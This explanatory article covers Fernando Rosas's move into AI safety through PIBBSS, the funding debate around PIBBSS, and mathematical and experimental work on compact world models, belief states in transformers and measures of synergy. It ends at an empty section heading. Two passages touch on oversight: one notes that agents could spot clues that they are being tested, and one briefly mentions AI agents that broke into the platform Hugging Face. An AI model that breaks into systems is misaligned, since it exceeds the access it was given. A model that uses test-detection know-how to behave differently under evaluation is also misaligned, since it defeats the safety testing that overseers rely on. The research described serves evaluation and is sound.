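# Fernando Rosas, PIBBSS and complexity science in AI safety

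## Rosas's role at PIBBSS and the case for complexity science

Fernando Rosas is a complexity scientist and lecturer in informatics at the University of Sussex who now works on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the field concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Rosas came to it through PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a non-profit, now also called Principles of Intelligence, that brings researchers from the natural and social sciences into AI safety. He had spent years on the mathematics of systems with many interacting parts, such as brains, and now uses it to study and test AI.

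### PIBBSS and its programmes

Nora Ammann and a co-founder known as TJ started PIBBSS in 2021. When it advertised for staff in spring 2024, PIBBSS had about 50 past fellows, five affiliates and three full-time employees.

Fellows and affiliates differ in seniority and in how much they direct their own work. The fellowship lasts three months. In a review of its 2024 round, PIBBSS said it paired researchers, typically with a PhD or more, with mentors who already worked on alignment. That year's fellows worked in London from June to September. The affiliateship began in January 2024 and supports established researchers on their own projects. PIBBSS offered the first affiliates $5,000 a month for six months, with a possible extension to twelve. They had a call with an adviser every two weeks and a research retreat every quarter, and had to submit a quarterly progress report. By early 2026, the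 monthly stipend was $6,000 to $10,000, according to *Connecting scientists*, the home page of Principles of Intelligence.

### Rosas's career and affiliations

Rosas took a degree in music composition in 2002, another in mathematics in 2006 and a doctorate in engineering from the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile in 2012, according to the Orpheus Instituut's biographical note, *Fernando Rosas*. He then held research posts in Belgium, Taiwan and London. He worked first on communications networks, then on complexity science and computational neuroscience, and has recently moved entirely to AI safety, according to *Fernando Rosas*, his mentor profile at MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers.

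Rosas credits a PIBBSS retreat in March 2024 with bringing him into AI safety, in a testimonial included in a funding proposal that PIBBSS posted that year on Manifund, a website for charitable grants. He recalls that when he first looked at AI, he saw engineers trying to "brute-force bigger and faster models" alongside vague talk about policy, and had no idea how to start on the work he wanted to do. At the retreat he met people seeking "a rigorous and fundamental understanding of how deep learning works". PIBBSS chose the testimonial to raise money, so it is poor evidence of the organisation's quality, but it shows when he entered the field. In the same proposal, PIBBSS called him "a current affiliate who we are helping transition into the field" and credited him with more than 125 peer-reviewed articles.

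Rosas lists PIBBSS among his affiliations in *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025), an April 2025 paper on simplifying the simulated worlds in which developers test AI agents. He also acknowledges funding from the PIBBSS affiliateship and from the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British government research funder. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026), a January 2026 paper on measuring emergence, acknowledges the same two funders and the foundation Open Philanthropy, but lists only universities as his affiliations. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), an October 2026 paper with Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University, Rosas gives Sussex as his only affiliation. He acknowledges the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new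 name.

According to Rosas's undated MATS profile, the ARIA grant funds efficient ways to build world models that test AI agents before deployment. A world model represents how an agent's actions lead to the outcomes it observes. The profile also says that his work at PIBBSS combines computational mechanics, a theory of prediction explained below, with reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. PIBBSS and the ARIA programme are closely linked through Ammann, who stopped leading PIBBSS in 2024 to work on the programme but stayed on PIBBSS's board.

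It is unclear whether Rosas is still an affiliate. On his profile at LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, he now lists "XOR Labs" first, followed by Sussex, Oxford and Imperial College London. He does not explain what XOR Labs is or mention PIBBSS. The omission does not prove that he has left. Affiliateships run for fixed terms, and neither he nor PIBBSS has said publicly when his ends or ended. The documents show that he was an affiliate in 2024 and that papers published up to January 2026 drew on the funding.

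Rosas's documented mentoring is at MATS. Nadine Spychala, a PIBBSS fellow, spent part of summer 2024 on a preliminary study of how information-theoretic measures of emergence could be used in AI safety evaluation. Spychala was then finishing a doctorate on such measures at the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science, where Rosas also works, but neither Spychala nor PIBBSS names the project's mentor. The shared research centre is weak evidence that Rosas supervised the project, because PIBBSS drew its mentors from people already in alignment and in 2024 was presenting him as a newcomer.

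### Five ideas from his earlier field

**Complexity science** is the study of systems whose collective behaviour depends on the interactions among their many parts. Flocking birds are a standard example. In the usual computer model, each bird follows a few simple rules for steering in response to its neighbours, and these interactions produce the flock's shape and movement.

**Coarse-graining** means describing a system with fewer states by treating some of its detailed states as one. Mathematically, it is a partition, which puts every detailed state into exactly one group, as in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025), one of Rosas's recent papers. For example, recording a die roll as "odd" or "even" coarse-grains six states into two.

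**Mutual information** is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is written I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. For example, the roll of a fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.585, bits of uncertainty. Learning whether the roll is odd or even leaves three possible faces, and so log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits. The mutual information between the face and its parity is the difference, which is one bit.

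**Emergence** is the appearance in a whole of properties that its parts individually lack. When two fair coins are tossed, either coin alone gives zero bits about whether they match, while the pair gives the full one bit. Under Rosas's first measurable definition, which builds on cases like this, a feature of the whole system is emergent if it predicts the future in a way that the individual parts do not. His 2024 definition concerns levels of description. *Emergence* (2025), a review across the sciences, explains that a coarse-grained level is "informationally closed" when finer detail doesn't help predict what happens at that level. The reviewer could not see how this relates to novelty, another common way to define emergence. A positive result under either of Rosas's definitions is therefore a finding about prediction, and whether to call it emergence is a separate dispute.

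**Computational mechanics** is a theory of the smallest models that can predict or generate an observed process. It treats two pasts as the same state if they give the same probabilities for everything that might come next. For example, suppose a coin never lands heads twice in a row, and the toss after tails is always fair. A predictor needs only two states, "last toss heads" and "last toss tails", even though there are endlessly many possible histories. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, so researchers can use the theory to guess what a well-trained model should track internally. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) applies this reasoning to small versions of the networks that underlie language models.

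### Why bring this into AI safety

PIBBSS's argument starts with a comparison to civil engineering. People once built bridges by trial and error, and many collapsed. After a couple of centuries of insight, engineers can state that a bridge has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing under a given load. PIBBSS argues that AI developers cannot make a comparable statement because no mature science exists from which they could deduce a system's safety. They may need that science before they build a sufficiently powerful system, because such a system would have to work on the first critical try.

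PIBBSS sees two routes to such assurance. Developers could design systems from the top down so that they can act only in ways specified as safe. Or scientists could learn enough about how trained systems work to predict their behaviour from the bottom up. PIBBSS chose the second route, and regards the work as useful whether AI abilities grow smoothly or jump suddenly past the methods meant to control them.

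The bridge comparison makes a good case for wanting a science of AI, but it is less help in judging whether one can be developed in time. Bridge-building took a couple of hundred years to become a science, and in 2024 PIBBSS put significant weight on superintelligent AI arriving within roughly 3 to 15 years. Its answer, that AI safety has to get there faster, mostly restates the problem.

PIBBSS holds that intelligent behaviour in nature and in machines has enough in common for knowledge of one to inform the other. Its examples include research that uses the collective behaviour of army ants to understand groups of interacting AI systems. Ants and language models are very different, and an analogy between them could easily mislead. The mathematical tools of complexity science depend less on such analogies. Mutual information, for example, is defined for any variables with probabilities, so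 researchers can compute it without assuming that a model resembles an ant colony. They still have to show that they can learn anything about safety from the result.

PIBBSS also criticises the alternatives to complexity science. It calls black-box evaluations, which examine only a system's outward behaviour, insufficient, but it cites a consensus in the field and gives little further argument. Its criticisms of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside neural networks, are more specific. It says researchers in that area make too little effort to rule out the null hypothesis that the pattern they found is not real. It also says they label a network's internal features by apparent meaning, which can reflect a spurious correlation, and put too little emphasis on checking that an explanation is faithful to what the network does. These are reasonable demands,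 but better controls within interpretability would also meet them, so they are not, on their own, reasons to turn to complexity science. PIBBSS supports that turn by pointing to the neuroscientist Adam Shai, another affiliate, whose 2024 work with colleagues found patterns inside a transformer that computational mechanics had led them to expect.

Rosas's own stated reasons are narrower. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas and colleagues want to test agents in simulated worlds before release, but simulating the world accurately would take an enormous amount of computation. An agent meets the world only through its inputs and outputs, however, so a simulation only has to reproduce the relation between the two. Computational mechanics studies how different mechanisms can generate the same observations, which lets a designer compare candidate simulations and pick one that suits the purpose. The method assumes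 nothing about the agent's architecture or abilities. This is in slight tension with PIBBSS's low opinion of black-box tests, although the three authors also want to use their models to study what agents represent internally.

In their October 2026 paper, Riedl and Rosas base their case for complexity science on the lack of a shared criterion for saying that a model, or a team of models, shows "emergence" or "synergy". Without one, AI researchers can't compare such claims or properly dispute them. Riedl and Rosas propose to settle them by information decomposition, which separates the information about an outcome that is available from one part alone, from each of several parts, or only from several parts in combination. They also address the objection that networks, groups of agents and human-AI teams are different phenomena that happen to share a vocabulary. They reply that this is an empirical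 question, and that the success or failure of the framework's predictions will show whether it rests on more than analogy.

### Ryan Kidd's donation and the replies

The fullest public discussion of whether PIBBSS's approach deserves funding began with Ryan Kidd of MATS, who gave $25,000 and explained his reasons in *Why I funded PIBBSS* on 15 September 2024 (Kidd, 2024). His donation was small compared with the $1.2 million that PIBBSS named as its bare-bones budget. He gave the minimum that the Manifund project required so that other donors would have time to consider it.

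In his view, PIBBSS mainly supports basic research, some of which has a low chance of succeeding. He backed PIBBSS because this research might prove critical if alignment turns out to be much harder than he expects, for instance if early AI systems cannot be trusted to do alignment research, and because existing institutions neglect it. He thought MATS's mixture of basic and applied work was the better strategy overall, and PIBBSS a sensible complement to it. He also valued PIBBSS for developing "Connectors", his term for people who connect exploratory theory with experiment and sometimes found a new line of research. He estimated that Connectors take 12 to 24 months to develop, while the main MATS programme lasts ten weeks. He thought PIBBSS had a decent record of recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science, and named Shai's computational mechanics among the highlights.

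Rosas does not come up in the post, and Kidd admitted he did not know how to evaluate speculative basic research. His donation is evidence that the portfolio made sense to a well-placed observer, but it is not a judgment on complexity science.

Kidd also had reservations. He had not examined how PIBBSS selects people, and he urged it to publish its process and invite criticism. Clem von Stengel, who led the 2024 fellowship, agreed that PIBBSS did not do this very well. Dušan Nešić, the head of operations, replied that fellows go through written applications, trial research tasks and interviews, while affiliates come mostly through word-of-mouth recommendations and a proven research record.

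A commenter disputed the premise that basic research helps when alignment is hard. This person argued that the leading approaches to alignment all depend on AI improving gradually, and that developers will use those easier methods whether or not deeper theory exists. If progress then turns out to be sudden, the theory will have gone unused. Kidd replied that the theory would matter during a long lull in AI progress, or during a moratorium in which AI systems work on alignment and human experts have to judge the results. The commenter found the moratorium case the most persuasive argument available, but thought that work with such distant benefits should wait until a moratorium had provided the time for it.

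Kidd also worried that PIBBSS might be drifting from unusual ideas towards mainstream interpretability. Lucas Teixeira, the research director, said that developing new conceptual frameworks remained the central aim, but that he wanted researchers to test them quickly against current AI systems. Adam Scholl, another commenter, doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had worked that way. Teixeira replied that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not benefited from the industrial advances of their day.

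Ammann replied that she had not been entirely happy with PIBBSS's concrete research output after its first two years. She had seen intriguing theories come to nothing because researchers had no experimental results to guide their next steps. She still wanted ambitious theory, and would worry if experimental machine learning took up more than about a fifth of the fellowship, but she thought a theory makes progress when it yields testable predictions about a real system and can inform how people design one. *AI in a vat* consists mainly of definitions and theorems, so by Ammann's standard it is an early-stage result.

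## Mathematical results on simpler models of the world

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas and colleagues study how far a designer can simplify a simulated world without changing anything the agent could observe, no matter what it does or how clever it is. A simulation for testing a simple robot, for example, can leave out quantum physics and any place the robot cannot reach. The title refers to the thought experiment of a brain in a vat, which gets its signals from a computer and may be unable to tell that it has no body.

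### Interfaces, world models and transducers

An **interface** describes an agent's interaction with the world from the outside, giving the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions. Outcomes can depend on past and present actions but not later ones.

A **world model** adds hidden states that could produce the interface. Once the current state and action are known, nothing earlier helps predict the current outcome. Future actions cannot affect past states.

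A **transducer** is a world model in which the next state depends only on the current state, action and outcome. It has a starting distribution p(s₀) and a rule κ(y, s′ | a, s), which is the probability of producing outcome y and moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Multiplying the steps together gives the joint probability of a run:

p(y₀…yₜ, s₀…sₜ₊₁ | a₀…aₜ) = p(s₀) × κ(y₀, s₁ | a₀, s₀) × … × κ(yₜ, sₜ₊₁ | aₜ, sₜ)

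Summing this over all the hidden states gives the interface. Every interface has at least one transducer, because a designer can always use the entire history as the state. This is very wasteful, but many other transducers produce the same interface, and the designer can choose among them.

The paper's example is a robot with 13 cards. The robot can shuffle them or move the top card to the bottom, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. The cards have 13! (about 6.2 billion) possible orders. Rosas and colleagues replace these with a count of the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² states. That is too few, because the first card comes round again after 13 moves and the order of the colours then matters. Remembering the order takes at most 16,383 states, which is still far fewer than 6.2 billion.

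A smaller example, a world with three states, is easier to follow through all the results. States A and B give outcome 1 with probability 0.9, and C gives it with probability 0.2; otherwise the outcome is 0. The agent can "wait", which leaves the state unchanged, or "push". With probability 0.5, a push changes the state from A or B to C, or from C to A, and otherwise does nothing. At each step the current state produces the outcome first, and then the state changes or stays the same, independently of that outcome. So a push in state A gives outcome 1 and a move to C with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

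### Merging states that behave alike

The most natural simplification is to merge states that behave in the same way, which computer scientists call **bisimulation**. Two states can merge if, for every action, they have the same probability of giving each outcome and moving into each group of merged states. *AI in a vat* defines this slightly too loosely, because it compares the probabilities of moving only after summing them over all outcomes. Suppose two states each give outcomes 0 and 1 with equal probability. One moves to A after a 1 and to C after a 0, and the other does the reverse. The printed definition would merge them, although an agent could tell them apart. The paper's proof uses the stricter condition, so the result still holds.

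A and B meet the condition. Both give outcome 1 with probability 0.9 under either action. From either state, "wait" leaves the world where it is, while "push" moves it to C with probability 0.5 and otherwise keeps it in the group {A,B}. C gives outcome 1 much less often, so it has to remain separate. Merging A and B reduces the three-state world to two states, and Rosas and colleagues prove that merging of this kind never alters the interface. Even if A and B were two different cities, the agent could not find out which one it was in by any experiment available to it.

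The equivalence has to be exact. If B gave outcome 1 with probability 0.899, the designer could not merge it with A, even though an agent would need hundreds of thousands of observations to notice the difference. Probabilities in a realistic simulation will rarely match exactly, so a practical method would have to tolerate small errors and limit their effect on the test. The paper leaves approximate merging to future work.

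### Getting below the limit of merging

Merging can also fail to produce the smallest model. Suppose the example had another state, D, that behaved in every respect like a fair coin toss between A and C. D would give outcome 1 with probability 0.55, which matches neither A nor C, so merging would keep it. But D is redundant, because whenever the world would have entered D, the designer can send it to A or C with equal probability instead.

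Rosas and colleagues detect such redundancy by listing, for each state, the probabilities of all outcome sequences under all action sequences. They then count how many of these lists are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If this count, the "canonical dimension", equals the number of states, no ordinary transducer can produce the interface with fewer states. The two-state model has a canonical dimension of two, so it is as small as possible.

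A count lower than the number of states does not guarantee that a smaller ordinary transducer exists. For some interfaces, no ordinary transducer has as few states as the canonical dimension. Even where one does, the authors knew of no general algorithm for building it. The problem was only partly solved for hidden Markov models, which are transducers without actions.

**Generalised transducers** avoid this difficulty by allowing negative "probabilities" for the hidden states, as long as they sum to one. The observable outcomes keep their ordinary probabilities. A designer can then always use standard linear algebra to reduce a finite model to the fewest possible states, and the paper gives a procedure.

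The drawback is that the hidden states no longer describe anything that could happen. A computer cannot move to a state with probability −0.2, so the designer cannot sample a history of the simulated world. The designer can still calculate the probability of each next outcome and sample one, which is enough to keep an agent supplied with observations. But if the agent misbehaves, the tester has no account of what was going on in the world at the time.

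### What an agent could learn

The hidden states describe the world, but an agent only has its record of actions and outcomes. The best it can do is to hold a **belief state**, a probability for each hidden state given that record. If b(s) is the current belief in state s, the belief in s′ after action a and outcome y is

b′(s′) = (1/Z) × Σₛ κ(y, s′ | a, s) b(s)

where the sum runs over all current states and Z makes the new beliefs add up to one.

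In the two-state model, an agent starts by giving {A,B} and C a probability of 1/2 each. It waits and sees outcome 1. The weight on {A,B} is 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45, and the weight on C is 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.10. Dividing 0.45 by the total of 0.55 gives a new belief of 9/11, or about 82%, in {A,B}. If the agent had pushed instead, its belief would have been 1/2, because a push leaves the world equally likely to be in either state wherever it started.

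These beliefs can serve as the states of a transducer with the same interface. Rosas and colleagues prove that if a model's states hold only information from the past, merging states reduces it to one particular model, the **epsilon-transducer**. It groups histories as computational mechanics does, but only if they give the same predictions for every possible course of future action. It is therefore the smallest predictive model, and it captures the most any agent could learn through that interface. This gives researchers a specific structure to look for inside trained networks. The epsilon-transducer leaves out an agent's goals, which also affect what the agent does with its beliefs.

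The smallest predictive model can still be infinitely large. In the two-state example, each outcome of 1 after a wait multiplies the odds on {A,B} by 4.5, and each 0 divides them by 8. No two combinations of ones and zeros give the same odds, so an agent that keeps waiting can reach infinitely many beliefs, each with its own prediction for the next outcome. An ideal predictor of this world therefore needs infinitely many states, although a simulation needs only two. The paper acknowledges that this can happen and treats it as a reason to develop approximations.

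*AI in a vat* concludes from these results that there is a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. Generalised transducers are the most compact, but their states are opaque. The epsilon-transducer's states are meaningful, since each is something an agent could know, but there may be far too many of them. The paper has no numerical measure of interpretability, so this is a comparison between types of model, not a theorem about all of them. The conflict also does not always arise. The ordinary two-state model is as small as any generalised one, and a tester can easily read its states.

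### Running the world backwards

After a bad outcome, a tester may want to work back from the final state to its causes. Rosas and colleagues call a transducer reversible if the tester can do this one step at a time and still reproduce the same interface. This requires that p(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, all actions) = p(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ), which means that, given the next state and the action taken at that step, the agent's other actions give no further information about the previous state.

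Whether the two-state model meets the condition depends on its starting probabilities. If {A,B} and C are equally likely at first, they stay equally likely whatever the agent does, and the model is reversible. If {A,B} starts with probability 0.8, its probability stays there until the first push and then falls to 0.5. To step back across a later push, the tester would need to know whether the agent had pushed before, so the model is not reversible. A more extreme case is a world that repeats the agent's previous action as its next outcome. If this world ran in reverse, each action would determine an outcome that came before it.

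Failing the condition is a limited handicap, because the paper's appendix shows that a tester who has the complete list of actions can run any transducer backwards. Someone investigating a failed test would normally have that list. The tester can also calculate beliefs about the starting state without reversing the model. Suppose the agent in the example begins at 1/2, pushes and sees outcome 1. The outcome doesn't help predict what comes next, because the agent's belief about the present state is still 1/2. It is considerably more useful for explaining what happened, because it came from the state before the push and puts the probability that the world started in {A,B} at 9/11.

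All of these methods start from an interface that the designer already knows, and they preserve any errors in the simulation they simplify. They guarantee that no agent, however intelligent, can tell the simplified simulation from the full one. The guarantee does not cover differences between the full simulation and reality, which is where an agent would find clues that it was being tested. Finding out how the real world responds to an agent's actions is probably the harder part, and the theorems do not help with it.

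### Software and hardware in nature

Rosas had already worked on a related problem that didn't involve an agent. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask when a coarse-grained level of a system can be predicted and controlled without reference to its details. Their model is computer software. When a script runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the state of individual electrons in the transistors. The paper appeared in February 2024, a month before the PIBBSS retreat that brought Rosas into AI safety, and acknowledges no PIBBSS funding.

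The authors define three ways in which a coarse-grained level can be self-contained:

- **Informational closure** means, as noted earlier, that finer detail does not help to predict the level's future. If X is the detailed process and Z the coarse-grained one, then I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).
- **Causal closure** compares two minimal predictors of Z's future, one built from Z's past and one from X's past. It holds when the two have equivalent states, so that every difference that matters to Z's future is visible at the level of Z.
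- **Computational closure** holds when the minimal predictive model of Z is a coarse-graining of the minimal predictive model of X.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together. When Z depends only on the present state of X, these two closures also guarantee computational closure, but computational closure does not guarantee them.

One of their examples is a gas of n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule switches chambers with probability q. If the first chamber holds z molecules, its count falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. Neither probability depends on which molecules are where, so the count is closed. Forty molecules have about 1.1 trillion possible arrangements but only 41 possible counts, and simulating the counts alone is still exact.

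This is the same kind of saving as merging A and B. In the gas example, a scientist chooses to preserve the count, whereas in *AI in a vat* the agent's senses and possible actions determine what to preserve.

Closure is weaker evidence of "software" than the name suggests. Pure random noise is informationally closed, because nothing at any level predicts it. Rosas and colleagues class noise as computationally trivial because its minimal model has a single state. Unless researchers observe the whole system, the test for causal closure supports claims about prediction, not about the effects of intervening. The theory also assumes discrete states and statistics that don't change over time, and Rosas and colleagues admit that estimating the predictive models of large systems from data is difficult. They cite the opacity of deep learning as a motivation, but the only neural network in the paper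 is a simple textbook model of memory.

### Splitting the model, or tying it to one agent

Two later papers, both with Rosas as last author, look for ways to simplify models beyond what merging can achieve. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) breaks one large transducer into a network of smaller ones. Combining modules multiplies their numbers of states, so three modules with ten states each make a single model with 1,000. Keeping them separate avoids that growth and lets a computer update them in parallel. Nowak lists PIBBSS as an affiliation on this paper, but Rosas does not.

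The method tests whether a group of variables could be the output of a transducer driven by the rest. If the hidden states are known, it measures how much information the past adds about the future once the present hidden state and future inputs are given. If only inputs and outputs are known, it measures how much information past outputs add about future inputs beyond what past inputs provide. If the amount is zero, the group can become a separate module.

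The paper illustrates this with an imaginary Mars rover. The rover's camera images depend on motor commands only through its position, so navigation can be modelled separately. So can the weather, because the rover's commands don't affect it. Battery and temperature have to be modelled together, because the heater needs power and the battery's efficiency depends on temperature. For a daytime trip with ample power, a designer could then drop everything except navigation.

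The main restriction is that Boyd and colleagues only treat networks without feedback. An agent under test creates feedback by choosing its actions in response to earlier outcomes. Those outcomes then carry information about its future actions, so the test on inputs and outputs could be positive even in an ordinary world. The split may also not be unique, and computing it requires further assumptions, such as a finite time horizon.

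Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, separate three things that a "world model" might predict: observations given actions, actions given observations, or the stream of both that a particular agent and its environment produce. The smallest models for the three generally differ, which offers a way around the problem of infinite size. In the two-state example, the number of possible beliefs is infinite because the agent can wait indefinitely. An agent that always pushed after a single wait would hold only three beliefs: 1/2, 9/11 and 1/9.

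In the paper's own, similar example, one action resets a hidden bit at random and the other holds it in place, while the agent sees a noisy reading. A model that covers every possible series of actions needs infinitely many states. A model restricted to the actions of a simple controller, which never holds more than twice before resetting, needs only six. Five cover situations that arise, and the sixth is a catch-all for actions the controller never takes at that point. Baltieri and colleagues also prove that the joint model of agent and environment always determines a restricted model like this, which has at most one more state than the joint model.

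The saving requires assumptions about the agent, whereas *AI in a vat* was attractive for safety testing because it made none. A restricted model is only valid for the behaviour used to build it. If the agent shows new behaviour, which is much of what a safety test is meant to find, the model goes to its catch-all state and makes no further predictions.

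## Experiments on language models and groups of agents

The theorems about belief states describe what an ideal predictor would track. Researchers have to test by experiment whether trained networks track the same things, and they have done so mainly with small networks and artificial data.

### Belief states inside networks

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) reported the experiment that PIBBSS cites in support of its approach. Rosas had no part in it, but Shai and Lucas Teixeira listed PIBBSS as an affiliation on the paper.

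Shai and colleagues generated sequences in a three-letter alphabet from a process with three hidden states, and trained a small transformer to predict the next letter without showing it the states. A belief state assigns a probability to each hidden state, and can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For this process, the belief states of an ideal observer form a fractal. The researchers looked for this fractal in the network's residual stream, the list of numbers (64 in this case) that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Using linear regression, they recovered the three probabilities from those numbers, and the fractal with them.

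A regression with 64 inputs can find patterns that aren't there. But when the researchers fitted this one on 20% of the data, it still reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, it put every point near the centre of the triangle.

A second process produced two random bits and then a third that depended on whether they matched. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the network's internal representations closely followed distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). This suggests that the network stored more than its next prediction.

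These processes had only three to five hidden states. The experiment showed that researchers could read beliefs from the network, but it did not show that the network used them. For natural language, a full belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a large model could hold only a compressed version.

One way to compress beliefs is to track separate parts of the world separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks do this in *Transformers learn factored representations*. Rosas is one of the paper's nine authors, and it acknowledges no PIBBSS funding. The researchers ran five independent processes at once and merged their outputs into one of 432 symbols, with nothing to show that each symbol had five components. A joint belief about all five processes varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only two each,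 or ten in all. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, compared with the 135 that a joint belief would have needed.

The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few to represent the joint belief. Better evidence comes from networks with 480 dimensions, which also learned the compact form. The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones. A false symbol misleads an observer about all five processes, so the beliefs become linked and tracking them separately reduces accuracy. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions early in training, and expanded later if the noise was heavy. This suggests that transformers have a built-in tendency to split the world into parts, at least at this scale.

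Groups of agents are harder to split, because each agent's actions affect what the others observe. Boyd and colleagues' theory of modules excluded such feedback. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, November 2026), with Rosas as third author, includes it. The paper gives the AI agents that broke into the platform Hugging Face as one example of what groups can do together. Rosas lists XOR Labs as his first affiliation, as he does on his LessWrong profile, and PIBBSS is not among the paper's funders.

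The agents in the experiments are simple transducers, not language models. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that an observer's beliefs about two such agents remain separable if they start out independent and the observer sees everything that passes between the agents. A transformer trained on these exchanges represented its beliefs about each agent separately, and linear regression recovered both almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992).

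The researchers also tested whether the network used these beliefs. They replaced its belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence, which moved its next prediction about 98% of the way to the one the new belief implied. This is much stronger evidence than a regression alone, although the method did not work well for every process they tried.

In another experiment, the researchers hid one agent's actions from the networks. Representing an ideal observer's beliefs then took about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the trained networks also used more dimensions. Someone who monitors only one side of an exchange may therefore need a more complicated model than someone who sees all of it.

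Ehrlich and colleagues hope that auditors will eventually be able to interpret and steer a large model one component at a time. But they prove in their first theorem that any joint process can be described as agents in feedback, so finding such a description is not evidence that a model contains agents. A compact description would be more informative, but a process may have several compact descriptions. In all these experiments, the researchers could calculate the correct beliefs in advance, which they cannot do for a commercial language model.

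### Measuring synergy

Riedl and Rosas propose a measure of emergence that requires only recorded behaviour. They call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about a relevant outcome that they do not carry separately. The term "emergent abilities" usually refers instead to skills that appear suddenly as models grow, and this suddenness can be an artefact of how researchers score the tests.

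For two sources X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, information decomposition gives three equations:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

Red is the redundancy, Un₁ and Un₂ are the unique information in each source, and Syn is the synergy. With three equations and four unknowns, researchers have to define one term before they can calculate the rest. A common choice, minimum mutual information, sets the redundancy to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). In the earlier example of whether two coins match, the redundancy is zero and the synergy is one bit. If both sources are copies of a one-bit Y, the redundancy is one bit and the synergy is zero.

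Different definitions agree on these simple cases but not on others. Suppose Y is 1 only when two fair random bits are both 1. Together they carry 0.811 bits of information about Y, and each alone carries 0.311. Minimum mutual information therefore gives a redundancy of 0.311 bits and a synergy of 0.5 bits. Another definition, which Rosas helped to develop, counts only what someone could disclose about Y without revealing anything about either bit. It gives a synergy of 0.311 bits.

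Riedl and Rosas reply that no definition suits every purpose, because some of the properties people want from one are incompatible. They advise researchers to justify their choice and repeat the analysis with a different measure. That is reasonable, but it means the amount of synergy depends partly on convention. This affects their criterion for emergence less, because the criterion requires only that synergy be above zero, which it is under both definitions here.

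### A practical test for emergence

The number of terms grows very quickly with the number of sources, from 4 for two sources to 18 for three and almost 8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas accept that the full decomposition is intractable for six or more variables, and recommend shortcuts. One starts from a macro variable V, a feature of the whole system such as the centre of a flock. It takes the information that V carries about its own future and subtracts the information that each part carries about that future:

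Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σₖ I(Xₖ now; V next)

A positive score is evidence of synergy. Three small systems show how the test works and where it fails:

- **Persistent parity.** Two bits change at random, but their parity (whether they match) never changes. If V is the parity, it carries one bit about its own future, while neither part carries any. The score is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1.
- **A copied bit.** Two parts each hold a copy of one random bit that never changes, and V is that bit. The score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.
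- **Both together.** Three parts each hold a copy of an unchanging shared bit, plus a private bit. The private bits change at random, but whether their sum is odd or even never does. If V combines this parity with the shared bit, it carries two bits about its own future. Each part carries one, from its copy of the shared bit. The score is 2 − 3 = −1.

The last two systems get the same score, although one has no synergy and the other has one bit of it. A negative score is therefore inconclusive, as Riedl and Rosas warn. This is a serious weakness for tests of AI agents, because agents that run on the same model are likely to have a lot in common.

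The test goes wrong in the third system because it subtracts the shared bit three times instead of once. In the January 2026 paper that the PIBBSS affiliateship helped to fund, Sas and colleagues propose a first-order correction that adds back (n − 1) times the information that all n parts share. Here n is 3 and the parts share 1 bit, so the correction adds 2 bits. This raises the score from −1 to +1, which equals the synergy in the parity.

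The first-order correction works only for information that every part has. Suppose two parts held the parity bits and three others held the copies. The uncorrected score would again be −1, but no information would be common to all five parts, so the first-order correction would add nothing. Higher-order corrections add back information that smaller groups share, but they take more computation. In this example, the score would reach +1 only with the third-order correction.

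The first-order correction raised the average score for a simulated flock of ten birds circling in rigid formation from −1.39 to 0.66, and the score for schools of ten real fish from −0.01 to 0.98. Sas and colleagues had expected a positive score for the fish because schooling looks emergent, so this result partly confirms that the measure matches intuition. The correction also depends on the definition of redundancy. Sas and colleagues used minimum mutual information, which tends to overestimate redundancy, and with ten parts the first-order correction multiplies any overestimate by nine.

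### Synergy in the layers of language models

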